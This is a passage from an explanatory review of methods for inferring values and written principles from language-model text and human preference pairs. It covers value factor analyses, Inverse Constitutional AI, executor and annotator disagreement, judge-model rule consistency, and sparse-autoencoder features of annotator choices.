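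The Claude categories and the five factors both come from models' writing, so the grouping method matters more in explaining how they differ. Sorting by meaning separates safety from adventure, whereas correlation, like the co-occurrence behind Anthropic's four axes, makes them opposite ends of one factor. Correlation can also create very broad factors. Nearly half of the 92 remaining values ended up in Social Responsibility, perhaps because a subject that behaved like a well-mannered assistant scored high on all of them. Bouguettaya and Stuart mention a similar finding for personality words, where a language-model analysis produced one dominant factor running from socially desirable to undesirable.

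Bhatia and colleagues grouped dilemmas from the same collection differently. They scored each option on 207 attributes from earlier research and clustered attributes that tended to occur together. Their clusters include money and finance, sex and romance, physical health, and "family closeness and security". Most of these are areas of life rather than motives, and the last combines two things that Chen and colleagues keep separate. The posts came mainly from r/Advice, so the text differs a little, but that is unlikely to explain such a different kind of category.

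Meaning alone may also be a poor basis for grouping. Bouguettaya and Stuart ran k-means on embeddings of 2,818 personality words. The tightest of their six clusters contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", which have little in common except that they are negative and begin with a negative prefix. When they used the clusters to describe Reddit forums, one cluster accounted for over 83% of the trait words in most forums, while the Big Five showed clear differences between them. However, *semanticfa* (2026), which introduces software for this kind of analysis, cites several studies in which grouping questionnaire items by meaning largely recovered the intended factors. Both results can be right, because psychologists write several similar items for each factor, whereas ordinary personality words were not created to fit factors. Free value labels are probably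 more like the personality words than the questionnaire items.

Chen and colleagues also find support in the resemblance between their four categories and Schwartz's four broad groups. Growth corresponds to openness to change, security to conservation, achievement to self-enhancement, and benevolence to self-transcendence. The match is some evidence that Schwartz's groups suit everyday dilemmas, but the categories weren't derived independently of his work. Chen and colleagues chose the number four, GPT-4o's training data must have included a great deal of writing about Schwartz, and "benevolence" is Schwartz's own term.

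### What all the models share

Factors computed across models describe how the models differ. A value that all 693 subjects supported equally would not appear in any factor, just as a value present in every reply gets no weight on Anthropic's axes. The Big Five likewise describe differences between people and leave out what nearly everyone has in common.

Excluding features that vary little between models can discard a lot of information. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured 318 features of how 80 models act and write while carrying out tasks, such as how often a model plans its next step. Of these, 118 were stable within a task and consistent across tasks. The researchers removed 39 of the 118 because the models differed too little on them, then looked for factors in the other 79, so a third of the dependable features could not appear in the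 result. This is the right procedure for studying what distinguishes models, but it would be a poor way to find out what models value, because it would leave out values they share.

This objection applies less strongly to Ye and colleagues because the instructions they gave the models, which raised doubts earlier, can also make values vary. A model told to pursue power may show less empathy than usual, so empathy can vary across the subjects even if all 33 models have the same amount by default. Only a value that no instruction could shift would disappear entirely. "Helpfulness" may be such a value, since it was the most common one in the Claude conversations but is not among the 92 values in the five factors. The filter could instead have merged it with "support" or "service".

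Their tests would be unlikely to reveal such an omission, because a value that every model holds equally doesn't help pick the safer of two models and adds nothing to the correlations that the test of structural fit is meant to reproduce. Chen and colleagues' method can detect shared preferences. All three of their models preferred growth to benevolence, which a winning rate shows directly but a factor analysis across those models would have missed.

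Another way round the problem is to change one model repeatedly and compare the altered versions. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time through instructions, examples and two kinds of training, and measured how the other traits changed. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half of the variation. Training on example responses produced a similar pattern of side effects in the three models they tested, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. This kind of experiment can detect a trait that every model shares, because training changes its strength. But some changes occurred whichever trait the researchers targeted, so part of the pattern may come from the training process. The researchers also chose the 24 traits in advance, from psychology and AI safety, so the experiment could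 not reveal shared values outside that list.

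## Inverse Constitutional AI: written principles from preference pairs

The studies described so far used a model to look for values in text. A preference pair provides much less evidence of values because it records a choice but not the reason for it. Inverse Constitutional AI tries to recover the reasons. A language model proposes written principles that might explain the choices, and the researchers then check how many choices each principle predicts.

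### Running Constitutional AI backwards

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for training a model on a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language. The model first criticises and revises its own responses using the principles, then learns from the revisions. An AI then ranks further responses, and these rankings are used to train a reward model that guides the rest of the training.

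Anthropic's researchers said they wrote the first set of principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" (quoted in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, 2024). About 1,000 Americans helped draft another set for Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). The inverse method instead derives principles from choices that people have already made. Two groups developed it independently and presented it under the same name, *Inverse Constitutional AI*: Kostolansky (2024) in a master's thesis at MIT, and Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) in a paper that the ICLR conference published in 2025.

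Findeis and colleagues treat the task as compression. They look for the constitution c that solves

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o is the set of original choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices a language model M makes when it follows c, and |c| is the number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. Without the limit n, one could write a separate principle for every pair and "explain" everything. Findeis and colleagues mostly used five principles. In a test on artificial data with three underlying rules, one principle reproduced 52% of the choices, three reproduced 75%, five 87% and ten 90%, so using more than five helped little.

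### From choices to principles

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Propose. A language model sees a pair and the recorded choice, and suggests rules that could explain it. Each rule has at most ten words and begins "Select the response that...". The model does this twice per pair, and one of the two prompts asks only for bad traits, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds.
2. Cluster. An embedding model converts the proposals into embeddings, and k-means groups similar ones.
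3. Thin out. The algorithm keeps one principle from each cluster, chosen at random.
4. Test. An annotator model reads each pair without the recorded choice. For every remaining principle, it answers which response the principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply. These answers are the principle's votes.
5. Filter and rank. The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

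Take five pairs of replies to career questions, with two candidate principles left after step 3:

| Pair | Annotator chose | "gives more detail" | "leaves the decision to the user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | does not apply |
| 3 | A | A | does not apply |
| 4 | B | A | B |
| 5 | A | B | A |
| Correct minus incorrect | | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

If n is 1, the algorithm keeps "leaves the decision to the user". That principle correctly predicts the preferences in pairs 1, 4 and 5, and guessing on the other two gets one more right on average, so its accuracy is about 80%. The accuracy of "gives more detail" would have been 60%.

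If n is 2, both principles stay, and they conflict on pairs 4 and 5. A model that puts the user's decision first gets all five pairs right, while one that puts detail first gets three. The prompt includes instructions to follow whichever rules apply and to choose at random if none do, but it has no instruction for conflicts. The result depends on the executor, which is the rule or model that turns a list of principles into a choice. The next section covers how much executors differ.

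The example also shows that step 5 of the algorithm scores each principle separately, although the objective concerns the whole list. If two wordings of "leaves the decision to the user" scored highest, the algorithm would keep both and drop "gives more detail", even though the second wording adds nothing. Findeis and colleagues offer an optional second round of clustering to prevent this.

Step 3 is probably the weakest, because its random draw could pick a principle that fits only the pair it came from over a better one. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) found many such principles when running the algorithm, and instead keeps the principle closest to the centre of each cluster.

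Most of the accuracy seems to come from steps 4 and 5. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random selection of principles, accuracy fell from 87% to 52% on one artificial dataset. So the language model's first guesses at why someone chose a response are of little use without testing.

### Rules that the researchers already knew

Findeis and colleagues first built three artificial datasets of 30 pairs, each based on three rules. In one, the rules were matters of taste, such as preferring cats over dogs. In another, the preferred answers were truthful, helpful and polite, and the last reversed those choices. They compared the extracted principles with two baselines. One was the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, simply picking the better response. The other was a small reward model they trained on the same pairs.

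| Dataset | Model with extracted principles | Model without principles | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | 86.7% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, reversed | 84.4% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers tested on the same pairs from which they had extracted the principles, so these figures are not strictly reconstruction accuracy. This probably inflates the reward model's score most, since, unlike a list of five short rules, it can memorise 30 pairs.

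For the matters of taste, the paper says the rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. But the best constitution included "Select the response that emphasizes the calming and versatile nature of blue." A third of the pairs were about colour, so a constitution with the wrong colour should have scored 67% at most, and this one scored 97%. Almost certainly, the data favoured blue and the paper's description reversed the two colours. If so, the method worked as intended, extracting principles that described the data more accurately than the researchers did.

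### Ordinary human preferences

AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from the majority's choices in 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. They also reversed the choices to see whether a model could follow principles it would normally reject. GPT-4o wrote all the constitutions.

| Choices | Model that applies the principles | With principles | Without |
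|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.4% | 64.9% |
| Original | GPT-4o | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.5% | 35.9% |
| Reversed | GPT-4o | 66.4% | 26.9% |

On the original choices, the principles made little difference, and GPT-4o did slightly better without them. Findeis and colleagues expected this, since developers had already trained these models on similar human preferences, but it makes an accuracy of 68% hardly evidence for the principles. The median constitution for these choices included instructions to prefer responses that are "overly verbose and repetitive" and that use "more vivid and engaging imagery". A model that scores well with this list is probably relying on its own judgment, and Findeis and colleagues say they designed the prompt to let it fill gaps in the principles.

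The reversed choices are a better test, and GPT-4o's rise from 27% to 66% is large. Claude 3 Opus also improved, from 24% to 59%, with a constitution that GPT-4o had written, so more than one model can use the principles. But the gain may not come from the particular principles. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary rules may bring out an "opposite persona" in a model, making it pick the worse response even where no rule applies. Reversing every one of GPT-4o's normal choices gives 72.3%, more than the extracted principles achieved, so the single rule "select the worse response" might have done about as well.

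The lists also seem to depend on which 65 pairs the algorithm is given. The best constitution for the original choices began with a preference for "redundant information". Findeis and colleagues later used a smaller model to test a nearly identical principle on all 648 pairs. The principle applied to about 47 of them and predicted fewer than half of those correctly.

### Individual users and groups

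People might differ in ways that a majority vote hides, so the researchers also extracted constitutions for two individual users and two groups. The users came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The groups were PRISM annotators born in different regions. Group A was unusually fond of the model Mistral-7b, and Group B had an unusually strong dislike of Llama-2-7b. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing.

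| Whose choices | Own constitution | The other's constitution | No constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12 pairs) | 93.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| User B (9 pairs) | 94.4% | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 61.5% | 37.9% | 57.1% |

In every row, the person's or group's own constitution works best. For the two users, though, the improvement over no constitution is small, at about one pair in 12 and half a pair in nine. One of User A's principles was to prefer a response that "accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles", and another concerned the word "plagiarism". The researchers had asked for specific rules here, and the resulting constitution summarizes a few conversations more than it describes the user's values.

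The group results look more substantial. Group A's principles repeatedly favored conciseness, as in "Select the response that is concise and to the point", while some of Group B's favored more detail. Findeis and colleagues suggest that Group A likes Mistral-7b because of this preference for conciseness.

However, they had selected only pairs in which Group A chose Mistral-7b over another model, so any trait that sets Mistral-7b apart from its rivals would predict the choices. If Mistral-7b tends to write short replies, "concise" would rank first even if Group A valued its replies for some other reason. People elsewhere who chose Mistral-7b might well produce the same list. Adding the pairs in which Group A rejected Mistral-7b would help by showing whether the group still picked the shorter response.

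### Principles that expose a bias

Findeis and colleagues used far more data to find biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that looked like biases, and tested them on more than 13,000 pairs. In the table, the first figure is the principle's accuracy, which is how often it predicted the choice where it applied, and the figure in brackets is the share of pairs to which it applied. An accuracy below 50% means people tended to choose against the principle.

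| Choose the response that... | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is "overly lengthy" | 58% (97%) | 57% (97%) | 52% (80%) |
| uses a numbered list | 72% (18%) | 62% (46%) | 73% (12%) |
| takes a firm position and leaves out nuance | 49% (31%) | 57% (11%) | 59% (11%) |
| stays vague and too general | 26% (23%) | 27% (10%) | 30% (16%) |

The preference for longer responses is weak but very widespread. It appears even in PRISM, whose creators had told the models to keep their responses short. The preference for lists is stronger but affects fewer pairs. Assertive answers had an advantage on Chatbot Arena but not in PRISM. On AlpacaEval, the assertiveness principle applied to only about 70 pairs, so its 59% result could be due to chance. Findeis and colleagues add that people may have been reacting against models that hedge too much, in which case "bias" is a harsh word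 for the preference for assertive answers.

The wording of the principles needs the same caution. People don't choose a response because they find it "overly lengthy". One of the two standard prompts tells the model to name bad traits, so the model can easily describe a preference for longer responses as a preference for overly long ones. The researchers wrote that prompt and chose which of the 400 principles to present as biases.

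The method can miss biases too. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of bias about gender or minorities, but they warn that this doesn't mean there is none. Such biases affect few pairs, so the usual 10% threshold in step 5 would remove most principles about them. The threshold would also remove a principle about duty to one's parents unless a tenth of the conversations involved it.

*Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026), a Cambridge dissertation, builds on this use of the method. It presents Feedback Forensics, a toolkit that measures the personality traits that human feedback encourages in models.

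### Clustering first, or debating first

Kostolansky's thesis does the first two steps in the opposite order. Kostolansky embedded whole preference pairs and clustered them, hoping that pairs decided on similar grounds would end up together. A language model then wrote principles for each cluster from ten examples, and another model tested each principle on 30 further pairs from its cluster. On 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data, average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3% depending on the settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

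The clusters followed topics because most of the text in a pair is about its subject. Two conversations about ransomware will have similar embeddings even if one annotator rewarded a refusal and the other rewarded a helpful answer. Kostolansky writes that the thesis had found "another, more expensive way to do LDA", a standard technique for sorting documents by topic.

A few clusters did much better than average, and the best reached 83.3%. Kostolansky suspects that these were topics where one principle happened to apply, but luck could also explain the best result. That run had ten clusters, with an average of 67%. Even if every principle had a true accuracy of 67%, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the ten would get 25 or more of its 30 pairs right.

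Kostolansky also relabelled 10,000 pairs, half by a principle about harm and half by one about helpfulness, to see whether clustering would separate them. Nearly every cluster was a roughly even mix of the two. The two principles often favoured the same response, and when they did, the label could not show which principle had produced it. Kostolansky recommends writing a principle for each pair before clustering, as Findeis and colleagues did.

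Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) keep that order in *Democratic ICAI* but change how they generate the proposals. They argue that a single pass over a pair misses much of what goes into a complex decision, so they have a language model play several characters, or personas, that debate why one response might have won. If the winning response were a reply about the start-up offer, a cautious persona might point to its advice about funds, an ambitious one to its advice on learning, and a third to its concern for the parents. The researchers turn these competing reasons into principles, then predict choices with either a language model or a decision tree, which reaches a choice through a series of simple tests.

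Kingslin and colleagues tested this method on two datasets of preferences about creative work, where people plausibly weigh several things at once. On average, it predicted choices better than the other principle-based methods they tested, and better than asking a model to deliberate before choosing. Annotator models also preferred the resulting constitutions, but the improved prediction is the more useful finding because the annotators' preference mainly shows that the constitutions appeal to language models. The debate makes the list of candidates less likely to omit a good explanation, but every reason given in the debate comes from a model playing a role, not from the person who made the choice.

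### Why a good prediction may not be the reason

A principle can predict annotators' choices without being the reason for them. For example, longer responses usually cover more, so length and thoroughness tend to favor the same response. Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs and always choose the more thorough response, which is also the longer one in 90 of them. The principle "select the longer response" then predicts 90 of the choices correctly, even though no annotator cared about length.

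Length may even score higher than thoroughness, the true reason for the preferences, because length is easy to judge and thoroughness requires some understanding of the subject. If the annotator model recognises the more thorough response in only 85 of the 100 pairs, "select the more thorough response" scores 85 − 15 = 70, while "select the longer response" scores 90 − 10 = 80. The algorithm would rank length first and might report a bias towards length in people who had none. Only the ten pairs where the criteria disagree could reveal the mistake, and a sample of 65 pairs would contain six or seven of them. One remedy is to deliberately collect more pairs in which the criteria disagree, such as a short, complete answer and a long, padded one.

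Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They write that quite different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, and their software shows a warning whenever it produces a constitution. They also argue, convincingly, that a predictive principle can matter even if no annotator had it in mind. A reward model trained on the same choices might learn to prefer longer responses, whatever the annotators' reasons were. Prediction is close to the right test for a developer who wants to know what a dataset could teach a model, but it isn't enough for a researcher who wants to know what people value.

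An alternative is to ask people for their reasons. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explain their choices. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both responses ask what this means. The annotator objected to the tone of one, which asked the user to rephrase "in English" and came across as snarky and dismissive. The preferred response was also longer and named the unfamiliar words, so without the explanation, "select the more detailed response" would seem a natural guess.

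Bell and colleagues built a constitution of ten principles, half from such explanations and half from PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. They compared it with one they had extracted by the original method. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new one for their own use. This doesn't show that the explanations made the difference, because many who preferred it mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which were much more common in the general statements. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, they had no significant preference for either set.

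The explanations also underrepresent some principles. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the explanations in HelpSteer2 and 11.5% of the general statements in PRISM. For safety, the figures were 2.5% and 10.7%. Bell and colleagues think annotators rarely mention a principle that models already follow, because both responses in a pair usually satisfy it.

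## Why the same principles yield different choices: tests from 2026

When two principles in a constitution favour different responses, the principles alone don't determine which to choose. Inverse Constitutional AI usually leaves that decision to a language model that gives no reasons. In June 2026, a team that included the method's lead author tested how much this matters by replacing the language model with a simple vote count. With the same principles, about a quarter of the choices changed.

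### Discoverer, annotator model and executor

The team separates three jobs:

- The discoverer, a language model, proposes the principles.
- The annotator model casts each principle's votes.
- The executor makes the final choice for each pair. It can be a language model that reads the list and both responses, or a fixed rule that combines the votes.

A principle's coverage is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs for which it predicts the choice correctly. Suppose "leaves the decision to the user" applies to 20 pairs out of 100 and correctly predicts 15 of those choices. Its coverage is 20% and its accuracy is 75%. Guessing at random on the other 80 pairs would bring the total to about 55 correct out of 100, so an accurate principle with low coverage explains little. Agreement is the share of cases in which two executors, or two annotator models,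 give the same answer, whether or not it is right.

### Three principles, two answers

Suppose the annotator model has voted on two replies to the woman with the start-up offer:

| Principle: choose the response that... | Accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the decision to the user | 75% | A |
| gives more detail | 60% | B |
| is more encouraging | 60% | B |

Priority vote ranks the principles, here by accuracy, and follows the highest-ranked one that applies, so it picks A. Majority vote counts all the votes equally and picks B.

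Neither rule is right in general. If the principles' errors were unrelated, the best method would weight each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the principle's accuracy. The vote for A would weigh 1.10 and the two votes for B 0.41 each, so A would win. If the two weaker principles were 65% accurate, their votes would weigh 0.62 each and B would win. But real principles overlap. If detailed replies tend to be encouraging, the second vote for B should count for less than its full weight.

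A constitution contains no such weights. The team prompts the language-model executor to judge which response is better overall, based on the principles, and leaves the weighing to the model.

### How much the executor matters

The team ran the method with six models (DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four OpenAI models) on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. For each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, they extracted principles from 520 or 800 pairs and tested them on 128 or 400 others. Each constitution had 30 principles, whereas Findeis and colleagues mostly used five. The team built each constitution one principle at a time, adding the one that most improved majority vote on the training pairs.

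The table gives average reconstruction accuracy, with margins of two to three points. ICAI+ is the team's refined version of the method.

| Executor | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| LightGBM (many small decision trees added together) | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

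With the original principles, the language model and majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Combined with their accuracies, this implies that out of 100 pairs, both were right on about 49 and both were wrong on about 24. The language model did better overall, as it alone was right on 15 pairs and majority vote alone was right on 11.

The team suspects that the language model makes up for a poor list by ignoring weak principles, interpreting vague ones and adding criteria. That would raise accuracy, but the constitution would explain less of it. Comparing scores on the training pairs and new pairs gives this some support. Majority vote scored 69.5% on the training pairs and the language model 66.4%. On new pairs, majority vote lost nearly nine points and the language model only two, as one would expect if the model relied less on the list. The comparison is slightly biased against majority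 vote, though, because the team had chosen the principles to suit it on the training pairs.

### Rewriting the principles

Many of the original principles were very narrow. One was to choose the response with more specific hashtags. In DeepSeek's constitution for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of the 520.

ICAI+ tests and rewrites principles as it finds them:

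1. A language model proposes a principle that might explain a choice.
2. The annotator model votes under that principle on up to 100 training pairs. After the first 20 or 50, the algorithm can drop a principle that applies to too few pairs (under 2% or 4%) or has an accuracy below 55% or 60%, depending on the settings.
3. If accuracy reaches 65% or 70%, the algorithm accepts the principle as it stands.
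4. If accuracy falls between those limits, a language model sees pairs that the principle got wrong and pairs that it got right. It then rewrites the principle, often by adding an exception.
5. The process continues until there are 50 principles, from which the team selects 30.

One of the resulting principles favours specific details about features, "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

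Across the 18 combinations, average coverage on the training pairs rose from 14% to 51%. Average accuracy on those pairs fell from about 71% to 66%, but on new pairs it rose from 60% to 62%. The original principles had looked accurate because many fitted only a handful of training pairs. In a separate comparison, rewritten principles predicted choices better than those that had passed the tests unchanged, so rewriting helped in addition to filtering.

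After refinement, agreement between the language model and majority vote rose to 78.4%. The share of pairs that both got right rose from about 49% to 54%, while the share that both got wrong stayed at about 24%. Refinement mostly helped with pairs on which the two had disagreed.

The language model's own gain of one point is within the margin of error and came entirely from AlpacaEval, which had the smallest test set. The improvement in majority vote is more useful because a reader can check a count of votes but not a language model's overall judgment. However, the votes still come from a language model.

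### Why a small decision tree can't count votes

Kingslin and colleagues used a decision tree as one of the executors for their debate method. Each test in the tree uses the vote under one principle, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that gives the final choice. The tree's advantage is that people can read it, but it is very bad at counting votes.

Take an odd number of principles, d, all of which apply. Before the tree can safely choose A, it must have found at least (d + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the remaining votes could still give B the majority. At most (d − 1)/2 votes are then unchecked, so one leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) patterns of votes. A wins in half of the 2^d possible patterns, so the number of leaves must be at least

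2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

With 29 principles, that is 16,384 leaves. Priority vote needs only 2d + 1 leaves for d principles, or 59 here, because the tree can stop at the first principle that applies.

Researchers keep decision trees small to make them readable and to stop them memorising the training pairs. A small tree therefore tends to resemble a priority vote, however the annotators made their choices. The results fit this explanation, since with ICAI+ principles the decision tree agreed with priority vote on 95.5% of pairs and with majority vote on 83.7%. Someone who looked only at the tree might conclude that people rank their principles strictly, but the size limit would have favoured a ranking anyway. LightGBM avoids this problem by adding up many small trees to approximate a count, and it did about as well as majority vote.

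### One principle, several readings

The votes also depend on the annotator model. When two different models agreed that an original principle applied to a pair, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% when the same model voted twice. ICAI+ barely raised the agreement between different models, to 73.0%.

The team attributes a substantial part of the disagreement to real differences in how models interpret the principles. Out of 100 votes, two models disagree on about 28, and one model disagrees with itself on about 20, even at temperature 0, the setting that should make its answers most repeatable. The gap of about eight points supports the team's explanation, but it is smaller than the disagreement within a single model. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement. Without it, agreement between different models on the original principles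 is about 75%.

Even a principle about length can yield different choices depending on the annotator model. On *AlpacaEval*, always picking the longer response matches people's choices 62.2% of the time. When Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini vote for responses that were "overly lengthy", its votes matched people's choices only 52% of the time when the principle applied. The model was probably judging whether the length was excessive rather than which response was longer.

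Better writing alone may not solve this, because models also disagree about rules that people wrote with care. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared five judge models on 56 rules. Most tended to read rules broadly, but this varied by rule, and the models reached conflicting verdicts on many of them. Zhang and colleagues' judge models also disagreed about OpenAI's spec. In one case, o3 objected that a reply lacked a financial disclaimer, even though the reply's purpose was educational.

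A single model may also apply a rule differently when the rule is part of a list than when it is given alone. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's spec. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

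Liao and colleagues counted a judge as inconsistent when its verdict on the whole list of rules didn't match what its separate verdicts implied. Judges were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules and 40–80% when it had 57. Some of that rise is expected because errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of its separate verdicts, 57 verdicts would produce at least one false alarm in about 68% of harmless conversations. But accumulated errors can't explain why judges gave significantly different verdicts on 65–79% of the individual rules when they saw the full list, and were nearly always more lenient.

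This matters for constitutions because a language-model executor receives all 30 principles at once, and the annotator model votes under several principles in one request. Findeis and colleagues expected less interference between answers when a model compares two responses than when it judges one. That is plausible, but Liao and colleagues tested only single judgments.

A detailed definition leaves far less room for interpretation than a 20-word principle, which can help in some tasks. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that written definitions for each category, combined with panels of models, reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 when they labelled conversations. Most of the remaining disagreement came from ambiguous cases where more than one provision applied, so the problem of combining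 rules remained.

### Two constitutions for the same people

Different discoverer models also propose different principles. For PRISM, the constitution produced with DeepSeek v3.1 included understanding the user's concern and treating personal fulfilment as a goal, while the one produced with GPT-4o-mini included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. Language-model executors reconstructed 65.7% of held-out choices with the DeepSeek constitution and 66.0% with the GPT-4o-mini one.

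Readers might conclude from DeepSeek's list that PRISM's annotators want empathy, and from GPT-4o-mini's that they want practical help. Reconstruction accuracy gives no reason to prefer either description. The team chose this example because the two scores were so close, so it shows that such a disagreement can happen but not how often.

The constitutions may also differ in quality more than they appear to. With majority vote, DeepSeek's scored 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's 60.8%. That gap could be partly chance, since there were only 400 test pairs, but it is consistent with the suspicion that a language-model executor compensates for a weaker constitution.

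### What 65% accuracy is worth

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so 65% accuracy is equivalent to knowing the answer for 30% of pairs and guessing on the rest. That is better than chance, but a weak basis for claims about what people value.

It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the principles. On AlpacaEval, majority vote with the original principles averaged about 61%, slightly below the 62.2% from always picking the longer response. ICAI+ raised the average to 67%, a clearer success.

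The important comparison for the language-model executor is with the same model given no principles. The best available figure comes from Findeis and colleagues' larger test, in which GPT-4o without principles matched 33.8% of the reversed choices on 324 AlpacaEval pairs, so it would have matched about 66% of the original choices. In the 2026 tests, GPT-4o scored 64.1% on AlpacaEval with the original principles and 68.0% with the refined ones. The prompts and test pairs differed, but there is little sign that the principles added much to GPT-4o's default judgments.

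Noise in people's choices limits any method, but the size of that limit is easy to misjudge. On *AlpacaEval*, one person's choice matches the majority of three others only 65.7% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of responses, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical ceiling, which would leave a model that scored 65.7% with little left to gain.

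But a method might match people's choices more often than people agree with each other. Suppose each expert has an 83% chance of picking the more popular response. Two experts would agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of pairs of responses, while a method that always predicted the more popular response would match 83% of their individual choices. If the experts instead always agreed on 43% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree about 71% of the time, but no method could match their choices more often than that. The highest achievable accuracy could be anywhere between 71% and 83%. On AlpacaEval, one automatic judge built on GPT-4 matches the majority 69.2% of the time, more often than a single person does.

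Noise therefore explains a good part of the missing 35%, but probably not all of it. Reward models can still capture more, because they aren't limited to features described in words. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward model with a short list of named features on seven datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reward model averaged 0.766 and the features 0.672.

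To test how much the principles contribute, the same language model could judge the same pairs with the extracted constitution, with no constitution, and with a constitution extracted from unrelated choices. Only the improvement over the last two conditions would count as evidence for the principles.

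## What's In My Human Feedback: features that predict annotators' choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, released in October 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Movva and colleagues first look for ways in which paired responses tend to differ, without using the annotators' choices. They name each difference, then check which ones predict the choices. Inverse Constitutional AI instead starts with a language model's guesses at why someone chose a response.

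Earlier studies often tested a preset list of features instead. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used Claude 2 to brainstorm features, narrowed them to 24, and tested those on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data. This method could not detect preferences outside those 24 features.

### From two responses to 32 features

The method converts each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one from the other:

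e_Δ = e_A − e_B

Subtraction removes much of what the two responses share, such as their topic, which had dominated Kostolansky's clusters. But the numbers that remain mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features out of many, turns them into something people can inspect. Leaving out constants, it works like this:

z = TopK(W e_Δ),  ê_Δ = D z

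W turns the difference e_Δ into 32 feature values, TopK sets all but the largest (about four per pair) to zero, and D computes ê_Δ, an approximation of e_Δ, from the values that remain. Training adjusts W and D to bring ê_Δ as close to e_Δ as possible. Because so few features stay active, the approximation is most accurate when each feature captures a difference that recurs in many pairs.

The sign of a feature's value shows which reply has more of that feature. For two replies about the start-up offer, a feature for practical advice might be +1.5 because reply A has more of it, and a feature for encouragement might be −0.9 because reply B is more encouraging. Nearly all the other features would be zero.

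GPT-5, a language model, then describes each feature. It reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different pairs, producing five candidate descriptions. To check each description, a smaller annotator model reads 300 other pairs and decides which response fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the description for which these choices correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if even that correlation isn't statistically significant.

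On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed the test, compared with 4.9 when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, so the autoencoder helps produce features that people can name. The test is lenient, though. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a feature can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, at which its name accounts for about 3% of its variation. The average correlation was 0.33. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading the pairs behind them.

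### One feature's effect on a choice

The annotators' choices come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here z is the feature's value in standard deviations, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β is the feature's effect when length is held constant. The function σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model.

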